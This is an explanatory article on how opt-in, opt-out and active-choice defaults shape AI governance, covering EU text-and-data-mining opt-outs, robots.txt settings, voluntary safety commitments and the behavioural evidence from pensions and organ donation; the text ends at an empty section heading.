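# Default Rules in AI Governance: How Opt-In and Opt-Out Shape Compliance

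## What is a default rule, and where does AI governance use one?

A default rule is the rule that applies when the person entitled to choose does nothing. When someone dies without a will, inheritance law divides the estate. When an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan, workers who never return the opt-out form stay enrolled. Much of AI governance relies on default rules. AI companies train their models on text and images from websites whose owners have not objected, and on the conversations of chatbot users who have not changed the default setting. In most cases, the same companies are bound by safety commitments or outside inspections only if they volunteer for them.

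Suppose the owner of a small Czech web shop that sells ceramics wrote the product descriptions, posted some photographs, and has never thought about AI training. A company building an AI model sends a crawler, a program that visits websites and copies their pages, to her site. Under an opt-out arrangement, her pages go into the training data unless she acts to keep them out. Under an opt-in arrangement, they stay out until she agrees, perhaps by signing a licence. Active choice has no default, so she must answer a question about AI training before she can go on, for example while setting up the shop. Because she starts with no opinion, the default determines whether her pages are used under the first two arrangements.

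Real shops can face more than one default at once. EU copyright law puts them under an opt-out arrangement, but many small shops run on a hosted platform that may have its own default settings. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) examined who had written the objections to AI training on websites in five European countries. Shoptet, a platform popular with Czech shops, writes part of its customers' robots.txt, the file a site's operator uses to ask named crawlers to stay away from all or part of the site. Its preselected values allow search engines, leave AI answers unset and refuse AI training. A Shoptet customer who does nothing has therefore objected to AI training, while the owner of an otherwise identical shop on a platform without such a setting has not. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, a company whose network carries the traffic of many websites, has asked customers adding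 a new domain whether to block AI crawlers, which comes close to active choice.

### Opt-in, opt-out and how to leave a default

The terms "opt-in" and "opt-out" cause confusion because anyone who opts out of one legal position opts into another, as Ayres (2012) observed in *Regulating Opt-Out*. He gives the example of the American telemarketing rule, which lets companies call a household's landline until the household asks for do-not-call status. Ayres describes the household as opting in to that status, though most people would probably say that it opts out of the calls.

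Writers on AI also use the terms inconsistently. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) headed one section "Opt-Out Means Opt-In by Default", meaning that developers treat everything on the open web as available unless somebody objects. They want "opt-out by default" instead, which nearly everyone else calls opt-in. The clearest test is what happens to a party that does nothing. The arrangement is opt-out if that party is included and opt-in if it is left out. By that test, the do-not-call system is an opt-out.

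Ayres divides the design of any such rule into three decisions. Lawmakers first decide whether people may depart from the rule. If they may not, the rule is mandatory. If they may, lawmakers choose the default and then decide which words or steps are enough to replace it. Ayres calls the rule on that last point the altering rule. In American commercial law, for example, a sale normally carries a warranty of merchantability, roughly a promise that the goods are of ordinary quality. A seller who wants to exclude it must mention merchantability or use another recognised formula, such as selling the goods "with all faults".

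The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains all of these elements and is the legal background to the ceramics shop example. Its Article 4, *Exception or limitation for text and data mining*, lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which is the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information. The permission does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", and for online content the article gives "machine-readable means" as an example. The permission is the default, and the provision on reservations is the altering rule. Article 3, which covers mining for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, is mandatory, so a university that mines the shop's pages for a study can rely on it whatever the owner has reserved.

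Altering rules determine whether an attempt to leave a default succeeds. Lawenda compared the national versions of Article 4. German law recognises a reservation for online works only if it is machine-readable. Polish law also requires metadata, while Slovak law requires no particular form. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that a robots.txt file that blocked only some AI crawlers was not enough to opt out. An owner can therefore object in writing and in good faith and still be under the default. Lawmakers can also deliberately make a default hard to leave. Ayres describes altering rules that impede departure without forbidding it, and he calls the results "quasi-mandatory", between a default and a mandatory rule.

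Choice architecture is the broader term for how someone presents options, including their order and wording, the effort each one takes, and which one is preselected. Shoptet's settings page offers "allow", "disallow" and "not set" for each of three uses. If the platform changed only the preselected option, its customers would be just as free to choose, but their declared choices would probably be very different, since research on defaults has often found large effects.

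The EU's highest court is considering whether Article 4 covers AI training. Like Company, which runs web portals in Hungary, sued Google over the use of its articles in the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose a solution to the judges, advised that the mining exception generally permits training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). His advice does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. He also urged them not to answer the training questions in this case, partly because he saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warned that some of his views on such hypothetical points are provisional. For now, Europe's opt-out default for AI training rests on a reading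 of the directive that looks likely to survive but that the court has not confirmed.

That default also reverses the usual position in copyright. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors get protection automatically when they create a work, without any formality. Article 4 turns this principle "on its head", as Bersh puts it in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne*. *On Opting Out of Copyright* (Nottingham, 2024) describes the practical consequences. Ordinarily, someone who wants to reuse a text must get a licence and be able to prove it. Under an opt-out, the author must act first and, in a dispute, prove that the objection was in place every time a crawler visited, which is close to proving a negative.

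### Two purposes of a default in contract law

The theory of default rules comes largely from contract law. No contract covers everything, so courts have to fill the gaps. Traditionally, they filled them with whatever most parties would have agreed on if they had thought about it. If a buyer and a seller agree to a sale without settling the price, for instance, American commercial law supplies a reasonable price. The argument for this kind of default, often called majoritarian, is that it saves effort. If 90 out of 100 pairs of traders want the same term, a default that supplies it leaves only ten pairs to write their own, while the opposite default would leave ninety.

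In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that lawmakers should sometimes choose a default that one party does not want, to make that party speak up. They called this a penalty default. Their best-known example is the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill in Gloucester had stopped because its crankshaft was broken, and the owners sent the shaft away by carrier as a pattern for a new one. The carrier was late, which kept the mill idle longer, and the owners sued for the lost profits. They lost because the carrier could not have foreseen that a late shaft would keep the mill closed.

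An invented example shows why that default might be useful. Suppose the carrier has 100 customers, and a delay costs 90 of them £10 each and the other ten £1,000 each, for an average loss of £109. If the carrier had to pay for every loss, the ten would have a reason to keep quiet about their larger losses, since mentioning them might raise their freight charge. The carrier could not tell them from the rest, so it would charge everybody for a £109 risk and take the same care with every parcel. If instead the carrier owes only for losses it could foresee, a mill owner who says nothing bears nearly all of a £1,000 loss. He therefore has a reason to tell the carrier how much a delay would cost him, and the two can agree on a higher price and a faster cart. The default works because it is unattractive to the party who holds the information. It works only if that party knows about it, since a mill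 owner who has never heard of the rule will say nothing and bear the loss.

Lauren Willis, another law professor, adds the policy default in *When Nudges Fail*. Lawmakers set this kind of default at a position they think is good for most people and hope it will stay in place. Lawyers and economists call a default's tendency to stay in place its stickiness. Willis's standard example is automatic enrolment in American workplace pension plans. Shoptet's preselected refusal of AI training resembles a policy default, although a company chose it rather than a legislature.

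Article 4 is hard to see as a penalty default, because it is the site owner who has to act, and the owner usually knows far less than the crawler's operator about what the crawler collects and why. It might be a majoritarian default, if most owners are content for companies to mine their pages. But the small number of objections does not show that they are, because an owner who has never heard of mining leaves the same robots.txt as one who approves of it.

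### Four uses in AI governance

Defaults matter in at least four areas of AI governance. Each area has a chooser, the party entitled to keep or leave the default, and an addressee, the party that should honour the choice.

| Use | Chooser | Addressee | If nobody acts | Who gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website content for training | The rightholder, in practice often the site owner or its platform | The company that runs the crawler or trains the model | Under EU law, companies may mine the pages | AI developers, who get the material without asking |
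| Chatbot conversations for training | The user | The company that runs the chatbot | Where training is on by default, the company may train on the conversations | The chatbot company |
| Safety commitments | The developer | The same developer, which must keep its promise | The developer owes no commitment | The developer, which keeps a free hand |
| Outside evaluation of models | The developer | The same developer, which must give the access it agreed to | No outsider examines the model | The developer, which saves effort and avoids unwelcome findings |

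A safety commitment here is a public promise, such as one to test a new model for dangerous abilities and hold it back if the safeguards fall short. Outside evaluation means letting independent testers examine the model. Both are opt-in, so a developer that does nothing has no obligation. Website owners and chatbot users, by contrast, are included unless they opt out. In all four cases, AI companies generally benefit when nobody acts, although a platform such as Shoptet can reverse the default for its own customers, and a developer that never volunteers for anything may damage its reputation.

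These defaults also differ in who has to comply. When a website owner or a chatbot user makes a choice, someone else has to obey it. A developer that signs a safety commitment has to obey its own choice, so it decides whether it will be restricted at all. Most research on defaults has studied a different situation, such as pension plans, where the worker who stays enrolled is usually the person the plan is meant to help.

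Some duties in these areas are mandatory rather than defaults. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect reservations of rights made under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. A site owner can choose whether to make a reservation, but once she has made a valid one, the provider must respect it.

### Two meanings of compliance

In discussions of defaults, people use "compliance" to mean two different things. It can mean the choices a default produces, such as how many shops carry an objection to AI training or how many developers sign a pledge. It can also mean whether the people or systems those choices address obey them. Lawenda states that his study measured what sites declare, and he leaves what crawlers do to other studies.

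The number of shops kept out of training data is the number that object multiplied by the share of objections that developers honour. Suppose a platform switches its default and the number of shops with an objection rises from 2 to 60 in every 100. If developers honour every objection, 60 shops are out of the training data. If they honour half, 30 are out. If they honour none, the new default has only changed 58 robots.txt files. Hutiri and colleagues make the same point about artists, who are included despite their objections where developers disregard opt-outs.

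Declarations are also much easier to count, because anyone can fetch and read a robots.txt file. Finding out whether a developer later trained on the page is harder. Nottingham points out that there is no easy way to query a language model about a particular text in its training data, and outsiders have to trust what the vendor tells them.

With voluntary commitments, the two meanings can differ in the other direction. If four out of ten developers sign a pledge and all four keep it, the rate of obedience is 100 percent, but the pledge doesn't bind the other six.

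## How much do defaults change choices and outcomes?

Most of what researchers know about the size of default effects comes from retirement saving in American companies and organ donation, mainly in Europe. In both cases, switching the default greatly changed how many people counted as savers or donors. The effects on how much money savers ended up with and how many organs reached patients took much longer to measure and turned out to be far smaller.

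### Retirement saving

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account funded from a worker's pay, often with a matching contribution from the employer. Under the older, opt-in arrangement, new staff had to sign up, while automatic enrolment starts them at a preset contribution rate. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published the best-known study of the change in 2001, using records from one large company. According to a summary by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, participation rose by 48 percentage points among new employees, and by 11 points across the whole company fifteen months after the change. The second figure is lower because it includes staff hired under the old rule.

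Participation is a poor guide to the amount saved, since a worker who contributes 2 percent of her pay counts the same as one who contributes 10 percent. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) tracked savings at nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in the contribution rate, or both between 2005 and 2011. The new rules covered only people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

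They then reduced each worker's history to one number, the constant share of income that, if saved, would have produced the same balance after the worker left the firm. This rate includes the employer's contributions and subtracts withdrawals. They assumed a 5 percent return for everyone so that good stock market returns would not be mistaken for an effect of the default.

With everything counted, these automatic saving policies raise saving by 0.6 percent of income, or $240 a year for a worker earning $40,000. An estimate based only on the first year, assuming that 85 percent of workers accept the automatic increases, would be 2.6 percent, or $1,040 a year. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6 percent of income, automatic increases on top of existing automatic enrolment added 0.2 percent, and the two together added 0.8 percent.

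Part of the gain disappears because many workers under the old rule joined later or raised their contributions without a default. At one firm with a preset rate of 5 percent, the automatically enrolled group's lead in contributions fell from 2.3 percent of income at the start to 0.6 percent by the twelfth month. Some of its members would probably have chosen a higher rate if the firm had not set one. At another firm, participation rose by 72 percentage points, but the preset rate was only 2 percent, so total contributions rose by 1.6 percent of income even at the start.

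Workers also declined automatic contribution increases far more often than earlier research had suggested. Across 21 firms, Choi and colleagues found that 43 percent of the workers still employed there accepted the increase on the first date, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third. The earlier figure of 85 percent was based mostly on people who had not opted out before the first increase was due, without observing whether their contributions then went up.

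Job changes and withdrawals account for most of the rest. Among new employees in plans run by Vanguard, a large American investment company, 29 percent had left their employer within a year and 52 percent within three. Many employers let workers keep the matching money only after several years of service, so early leavers forfeit some of it. Leavers can also take their savings in cash, and on average they cashed out 42 percent of the balance. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, which are especially likely to be cashed out. During the study period, an employer could close a departing worker's account of less than $1,000 without asking and send the worker a cheque, and almost none of that money stayed in the retirement system.

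The sample is only nine firms, and their workers seem to have been unusually quick to refuse increases. When the researchers instead used Vanguard's higher acceptance rates, around 60 percent, the estimated gain rose to 0.9 percent of income for automatic increases alone and 1.1 percent for the combination. Even a gain of 0.6 percent was about a fifth of what earlier hires had been saving at the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment. But these estimates leave out the rest of a household's finances. Choi and colleagues cite later work by Beshears and co-authors, who found that extra unsecured debt offsets about 20 percent of the pension savings that automatic enrolment creates.

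The size of the loss also depends on the rules around the default. Many other countries with individual pension accounts don't let people empty them when they change jobs. The same default should therefore leave workers there with more money in old age, even if the same number stay enrolled.

### Organ donation

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Those given a default answer could change it with one click. One group imagined moving to a state where residents were not donors unless they signed up, and 42 percent agreed to donate. In a second group, where residents were donors unless they objected, 82 percent agreed. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79 percent agreed.

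The 79 percent is the most informative of the three numbers because it shows that most of these people were willing to donate when simply asked. The opt-in default therefore seems to have lowered agreement more than the opt-out default raised it. However, they were answering a hypothetical question.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared agreement to organ donation across European countries. It ran from about 4 to 28 percent in four opt-in countries and from 86 to nearly 100 percent in seven opt-out countries. These are probably the most famous numbers in the study of defaults, but the two sets of rates measure different things. The opt-in rate is the share of people who registered as donors, while the opt-out rate is the share who did not register an objection. Someone who had never thought about organ donation would therefore count as agreeing in Austria, where the rate was 99.98 percent,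 but not in Germany, where it was 12 percent.

In the same article, Johnson and Goldstein estimated a much smaller difference in actual donations than the roughly sixfold difference in agreement to donate. Using data from 1991 to 2001 and adjusting for differences in religion, education and transplant facilities, they estimated that opt-out countries had 16.4 deceased donors per million people and opt-in countries 14.1, a difference of 16 percent.

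Even that estimate compares countries that differ in many ways, and no adjustment can capture all of them. A better test follows the same country before and after it changes its law. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) did this for Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds of deceased donation rose by about 2.7 percent a year regardless of the default. The switch to opt-out was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in those odds, too small to distinguish from no change. If the new rule needed time to work, donations might have started rising faster after the switch, but they did not.

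*Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2005 and 2021 with 18 that kept opt-in throughout. Deceased donors increased by 1.21 per million, or 7 percent, relative to the opt-in countries, but the increase was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of roughly 18 percent, which includes the 16 percent rise that Johnson and Goldstein estimated. The lack of a significant increase therefore doesn't prove that opt-out laws never help.

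They also found, more surprisingly, that living donation, usually of a kidney, fell by 4.59 donors per million, or 29 percent, relative to the opt-in countries. To find out why, they ran a survey and three experiments. People under an opt-out rule were more likely to believe that the supply of organs already met the need, which made them less willing to donate to a friend or a stranger. The range around the 29 percent estimate is wide, and three of the six countries switched to opt-out during the pandemic, which disrupted transplants. But living donation also fell in the countries that had switched years earlier.

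Other researchers have been more favourable to opt-out laws. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* describes the evidence as mixed, because some studies link these laws to higher transplant rates but a cross-country comparison by Arshad and colleagues found no such advantage. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field, treats presumed consent as one of many influences on donation and recommends investing in the hospital services that recover and transplant organs. Dallacker and colleagues object that earlier before-and-after studies did not account for existing trends. This is a serious objection, because a country where donation grows every year will have more donors after almost any new law.

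#### What families do with a presumed yes

England switched to opt-out in May 2020 and the Netherlands in July 2020, and their records help explain why the laws have achieved so little. English law presumes that most adults who have registered no decision consent to donation, but nurses still speak to the family, and donation goes ahead only with the family's support. According to NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), the public body that runs the donor register, presumed consent applied in 1,092 cases across the United Kingdom in the latest reporting year, and families refused in 602 of them, or 55 percent. Almost 90 percent of families gave their support when they knew that their relative had chosen to donate.

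A family learns something about a person's wishes from a registered yes, but almost nothing from a blank record. People who register also tend to have discussed donation at home and may have relatives who already approve of it, which probably explains some of the difference in family consent. Still, the default provides legal consent without the evidence of what the person wanted that would persuade the family.

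In England, the share of families agreeing to donation fell from 68 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2025, and the number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 to 1,207, according to *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026). NHS Blood and Transplant designed its *Evaluation of the impact of opt out legislation on consent rates* (2023) to detect an expected 5 percent increase, but found consent significantly below the expected level.

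The law may not have caused the decline. O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales*, point out that England adopted presumed consent during the pandemic, so its early effect is hard to judge. Jansen and colleagues cite a government-commissioned evaluation whose evaluators considered presumed consent an unlikely cause of the decline, and they note that public opinion of the health service worsened over the same years.

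The Dutch reform went further by asking every adult to choose whether to donate, with an opt-out default that recorded those who never answered as having "no objection". By January 2026, 34 percent of adults had agreed to donate, 31 percent had refused, 24 percent were recorded as having no objection, and 11 percent had left the decision to relatives or another person. The request to choose produced many refusals, which rose from 16 percent in 2017 to 39 percent in 2025 among potential donors whose registration status was known.

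By Jansen and colleagues' yearly counts, about 23 percent of these patients had a registration that allowed donation in 2017 to 2019, and about 49 percent did in 2022 to 2025, counting both "yes" and "no objection". Yet doctors obtained consent for only slightly more of all potential donors, 35.8 percent compared with 33.8 percent before, a difference that could be due to chance. (The article's table appears to swap these two rates, judging by the number of patients in each period.) Families declined in more than half of the "no objection" cases, and many people whose families might once have agreed had now registered a no.

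Dutch donor numbers did grow, reaching a record 360 in 2024. Most of the growth in consents came from hospitals identifying more potential donors, about 1,170 a year after the reform compared with about 1,010 a year before it. The attention and money that came with the new law may have helped hospitals do this, but the increase in identified donors isn't an effect of the default on anyone's choice.

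### The average across many studies

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) estimates the typical size of the effect through a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of existing studies. It covers 58 comparisons of opt-in with opt-out, involving 73,675 people and subjects that included health, shopping and the environment. The average effect was d = 0.68.

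The letter d stands for Cohen's d, which gives the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals within a group vary. If people asked to opt in to a charity scheme give £50 on average, with a standard deviation of £20, an effect of 0.68 would raise the average under opt-out to £63.60. About three quarters of the opt-in group would give less than that if the amounts followed a bell curve. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the average difference was 27 percentage points. If 40 people in 100 pick an option when they have to ask for it, about 67 would end up with it when it is the default.

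That effect is large for this kind of research. Jachimowicz and colleagues compare it with the average effect of 0.23 in a meta-analysis of attempts to encourage healthy eating, such as smaller plates and nutrition labels.

The effects behind this average varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed that the default backfired. About 98 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance differences in who took part. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller ones on environmental choices. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of the same team, suggests this is because people care more, and disagree more, about the environment than about most purchases. With this much variation, someone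 planning a new default can't count on the average shift of 27 points.

### The dispute over publication bias

A meta-analysis will overstate the average effect if researchers and journals tend to publish successes and not failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this bias and found, if anything, the reverse. Their method estimated that eight studies with larger than average effects were missing, and that adding them would raise d to 0.80. They advise caution because such tests are less reliable when studies differ as much as these do.

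In 2022, two papers gave very different estimates of the average effect of nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is set up but leaves every option available, so the term covers defaults but also reminders, labels and messages about what the neighbours do. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues combined more than 200 studies in *The Effectiveness of Nudging* and reported an average effect of d = 0.43. In *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data using statistical models that estimate how many weak results are missing from the published record. Their corrected average was 0.04, close to zero.

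The corrected mean of 0.04 combines defaults with very different interventions, such as leaflets and text messages, so policymakers can learn very little from it about defaults. Mertens and colleagues had found that changing the structure of the options, which includes setting defaults, worked better than giving people information or reminders. After the correction, Maier and colleagues' results for that group were inconclusive. They also found that effects still varied between interventions, so some nudges could work well even if the average one does nothing.

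Employers' records are better evidence because they cover whole groups of new hires and don't depend on small experiments that might have gone unpublished. At three of the firms that Choi and colleagues studied, automatic enrolment raised participation by 72, 64 and 30 percentage points. The researchers found some of the policies by looking for sudden jumps in contributions, and they acknowledge that this could favour successful ones. But even if the sample leaves out failures, participation still rose by 72 points at one firm. The dispute is a good reason to treat 0.68 as a possible overestimate, but not to doubt that defaults can have large effects.

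A 2022 comparison of academic and government trials by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos calls for similar caution. Nudges increased the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 points in trials run by government "nudge units". Critics of nudging often cite these numbers, but as Choi and colleagues note, the comparison excluded nudges that change a default, so it cannot show how much default effects shrink when governments use them. DellaVigna and Linos attributed 60 to 70 percent of the gap to publication bias, which shows how much published results can overstate an effect.

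### Why outcomes move less than choices

Jachimowicz and colleagues defined the default effect as a difference in what people choose, so even an unbiased meta-analysis of that effect would not show whether defaults change outcomes. Under this definition, a study of donor registration counts whether or not anyone later receives a kidney, and a study of pension enrolment counts even if the worker cashes out the account a year later.

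Some defaults change outcomes as well as choices. Behavioral Scientist describes how Disney World made juice, fruit and vegetables the default with its children's meals, instead of fizzy drinks and chips. Children then consumed 21 percent fewer calories and 44 percent less fat. Very little can go wrong between this default and its outcome, because a family that says nothing gets the juice, and the child usually drinks it a few minutes later.

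A default can enrol many people who haven't made a decision, but it has much less influence over what they or others do afterwards. People enrolled in a pension have years in which to change jobs, refuse a contribution increase or withdraw the money, and many would have started saving anyway. Whether a registered organ donor actually donates depends on relatives who may never have heard the donor's views, and on a hospital recognising the person as a potential donor.

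An objection to AI training is more like a decision recorded on an organ donor register than a choice from a children's menu, because it too has an effect only if someone else respects it.

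## Why do people stay with a default, and what does switching cost?

Leaving a default often takes no more than a phone call or a few clicks, yet many people stay with one that costs them money. Researchers have proposed five main explanations, and any of them could apply to the owner of the ceramics shop. Changing her platform's setting takes effort, because she has to find the right page and work out what she wants. She may read the preselected option as a recommendation from people who know more about AI than she does. She may be attached to the current setting, because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. She may never have noticed the setting, or she may intend to change it and keep putting it off.

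The right remedy depends on why an owner keeps the default. A simpler settings page helps an owner who finds switching too hard, and a reminder helps one who has forgotten to do it, but neither does much for one who trusts the platform's judgement.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to separate the causes of default effects by comparing studies in their meta-analysis. Defaults had larger effects where they looked like a recommendation or like something people already had, while the effort they saved made no clear difference. But the studies differed in many other ways, so an experiment that changes one cause at a time within the same group is better evidence.

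### The Afghan payroll experiment

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, ran an experiment with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Roshan offered 949 of its employees a savings account on their phones. The researchers randomly set each employee's default contribution at 0 or 5 percent of salary each month, and employees could change the rate to anything up to 10 percent. They also randomly assigned each employee a match from Roshan of 0, 25 or 50 percent of whatever the employee saved, provided the employee didn't withdraw the money for six months.

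After two months, employees who had started at 5 percent were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving through the account than those who had started at zero. Among employees offered no match, 48 percent of those who started at 5 percent were contributing, compared with 1 percent of those who started at zero. Roshan would have had to offer a match of about 50 percent to get the same participation from employees who started at zero. Even when offered that match, 39 percent of the employees who started at zero stayed there and gave up the matching money.

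Every employee knew that the lottery had set the starting rate by chance, so nobody had reason to take it as the company's advice. Only six employees actively chose to contribute 5 percent, and most who opted in chose the maximum of 10 percent. A default can therefore have a large effect without an implied recommendation. The experiment can't show how much a recommendation adds when an employer or a platform has picked the setting.

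Roshan also made it easy to change the rate. Employees could call, visit, email or text the human resources department. Although 87 percent said they fully understood the product, only a little over 70 percent knew that a call to human resources would change their rate, so a minority may have stayed with the default because they didn't know how to switch.

To test for inattention, the researchers texted some employees their current rate and the number to call to change it. Only 6 of 224 recipients switched, as did 3 of 441 people who were asked about the account in phone surveys. These reminders came after the first two paydays, when 41 percent of employees had already changed their rate, so they reached people who had mostly settled on one. Some employees do seem to have been inattentive at the start, because 22 switched around the first payday, when they saw how much had been deducted from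 their salary.

A call from human resources worked better, though most employees still did not switch. The caller offered to calculate how much the employee would save at different rates and to change the rate on the spot. Of the 469 employees whom the researchers selected for this offer, 54 (11.5 percent) switched, and 47 of those 54 had asked for help with the calculations. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the mental effort of deciding how much to save. This seems plausible, but employees chose whether to ask for the calculations, and those already thinking of switching had more reason to ask.

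Attachment to the current state is harder to rule out. If employees were attached to their usual take-home pay, those who started out contributing 5 percent with no match should have switched away from that rate, yet 36 percent of them stayed at exactly 5 percent. If they were attached to the matching money, the default should have had little effect on those who got no match. Blumenstock and colleagues accept that a more complicated version of this explanation could still fit the results, in which employees quickly became attached to both their new pay and their new savings.

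When the six months ended, Roshan withdrew the match and asked each employee to make an active choice about whether to go on saving. Among employees who had started at zero with no match, 34 percent said yes. Only 1 percent of that group had opted in at the beginning, when they had to act to save. Some may have changed their minds, but the difference is a good reason not to assume that people who stay with a default prefer it.

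### Does more time weaken a default?

If people keep defaults because deciding is hard, giving them more time should make them less likely to do so. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) tested this with small charitable donations in *The Limits of Defaults*. They gave each participant 10 cents and asked whether the money should go to a children's cancer charity, using either an opt-in or an opt-out default.

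In the first experiment, 122 people took as long as they liked to decide whether to donate. The default made no difference overall, with 50 percent donating under opt-out and 48 percent under opt-in. Opt-out raised donations among those who decided in less than 1.6 seconds and lowered them among those who took more than 3.9 seconds. But people who answer quickly may differ from slower ones in other ways, so the later experiments randomly gave some participants two seconds to decide and the rest no limit.

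In the second experiment, where the donation was imaginary, 73 percent donated under opt-out and 31 percent under opt-in when they had two seconds to decide. With no time limit, the figures were 50 and 57 percent. In the third experiment, they were 86 and 32 percent at two seconds, and 74 and 57 percent without a limit, though the gap without a limit could be due to chance. In the fourth, which used a sample of 637 people chosen to represent the American population, 66 percent donated under opt-out and 64 percent under opt-in when there was no time limit. When White and colleagues pooled all their data, including pilot studies, the default changed the donation rate by 45 percentage points at two seconds and by 10 points with unlimited time.

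With only two seconds to respond, though, a participant who is still reading when the page moves on gets the default without choosing it. The fourth experiment gives some support to this explanation, because the default had a larger effect when the researchers did not warn participants about the time limit (65 points) than when they did (46 points). White and colleagues doubt the explanation because unwarned participants did not report being less able to respond. The stakes were also only 10 cents, so the exact numbers may not apply to pensions or copyright.

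The Afghan employees had six months to decide, and the default still had a large effect, probably because employees at Roshan could go to work every day without thinking about savings rates. Online participants with unlimited time had to get past the question in front of them to finish the study. So extra time probably weakens a default only when something makes people use that time to consider the choice.

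### A model of delay

The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in 1999 how someone can put off a worthwhile task indefinitely. In a simple version of their model, changing a setting takes *c* units of effort today and brings a benefit of *b* every day from tomorrow. The person multiplies all future effort and benefits by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.8, she gives effort tomorrow or next month 80 percent of the weight she gives effort today, so she is impatient only when choosing between today and later.

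Suppose the benefit would last for *D* days if she acted today. She compares two plans:

- Acting today is worth −*c* + β*bD*.
- Acting tomorrow is worth −β*c* + β*b*(*D* − 1).

If she expects to act tomorrow, waiting saves her *c*(1 − β), because future effort counts for less, but she loses one day's benefit, which she values at β*b*. She therefore waits whenever *c*(1 − β) is greater than β*b*.

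Suppose a person weights everything after today by β = 0.8, and a task that takes 5 units of effort would bring her a benefit of 1 a day for a year. Acting today is worth −5 + 0.8 × 365 = 287, and acting tomorrow is worth −4 + 0.8 × 364 = 287.2. She prefers tomorrow by 0.2, although either plan is far better than never acting, which is worth 0. The next day she makes the same comparison and delays again. By the end of the year she has given up a benefit of 365 to avoid an effort of 5.

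Impatience produces this result only if she is also wrong about her future behaviour. If she knew that she would put the task off again tomorrow, she would see that waiting loses her two days' benefit, worth 1.6 to her now, and saves her only 1, so she would do it today. A chooser who predicts her own behaviour correctly delays by at most one day in this example.

#### Small frictions

With these numbers, the chooser acts at once if the task takes less effort than 4 and never acts if it takes more. An extra form that raises the effort from 3 to 5 therefore makes her lose a whole year's benefit, even though the form itself takes very little effort. Some companies add such steps on purpose. The same form has no effect on someone who was going to delay anyway, or on someone who gains so much that she acts regardless. The effect of an extra step therefore depends on how many people are close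 to the threshold between acting and delaying.

The limit is also lower when the benefit is smaller. If the owner of the ceramics shop thinks that keeping her pages out of training data is worth 0.05 a day, she will put off any task that takes more than 0.2 in effort. A few minutes of reading about robots.txt could easily exceed that, even if objecting would be worth the trouble over several years.

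#### Deadlines

A deadline changes the comparison because, if today is the last chance, the alternative to acting is never acting, and 287 is better than nothing. If the last chance is a month away, the chooser in the example waits until the final day and then acts. Opening the setting only once a month would get her to act sooner, because by missing one opportunity she would lose about 30 days' benefit, worth 24 to her now, to save 1.

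But deadlines help only people who know about them. An employee who forgets the closing date can no longer change the default, and would have been better off without a deadline. Active choice avoids this problem because nobody can overlook the question.

#### Repeated opt-outs

Suppose ten companies each require a separate opt-out that takes 5 units of effort and brings a benefit of 1 unit a day. The chooser puts off all ten. If a single form covered all ten for the same 5 units of effort, it would bring 10 units a day. By waiting a day, she would lose benefits she values at 8 to save effort she values at 1, so she would fill it in today. Opt-outs that expire cause similar trouble, since a person who has finally acted faces the same decision at each renewal and may delay each time.

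#### Evidence for delay

Blumenstock and colleagues tested this account by estimating the Afghan employees' β from their choices between real payments at different dates. About 41 percent had a β below 1. Employees at the tenth percentile of β (0.67) were about 9 percentage points more likely to have stayed with their default than those at the ninetieth (1.36). The relationship held after the researchers accounted for salary, education and other differences, but β explained only about 1 percent of the variation in who stayed.

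They also randomly offered some employees an immediate appointment for the savings consultation and others an appointment a week later. If people put off mental effort, more should accept the later appointment. 79 percent accepted the later appointment and 73 percent accepted the immediate one, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was larger among employees with a β below 1, as the model predicts, but this result also became uncertain with a full set of controls.

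One employee said he had meant to change his rate in each of the six months but had never found time to think it through. Delay therefore probably explains some of the tendency to stay with the default at Roshan, although the direct evidence is modest. The model also leaves out people who have not noticed the default or have no view on it.

### When people do leave a default

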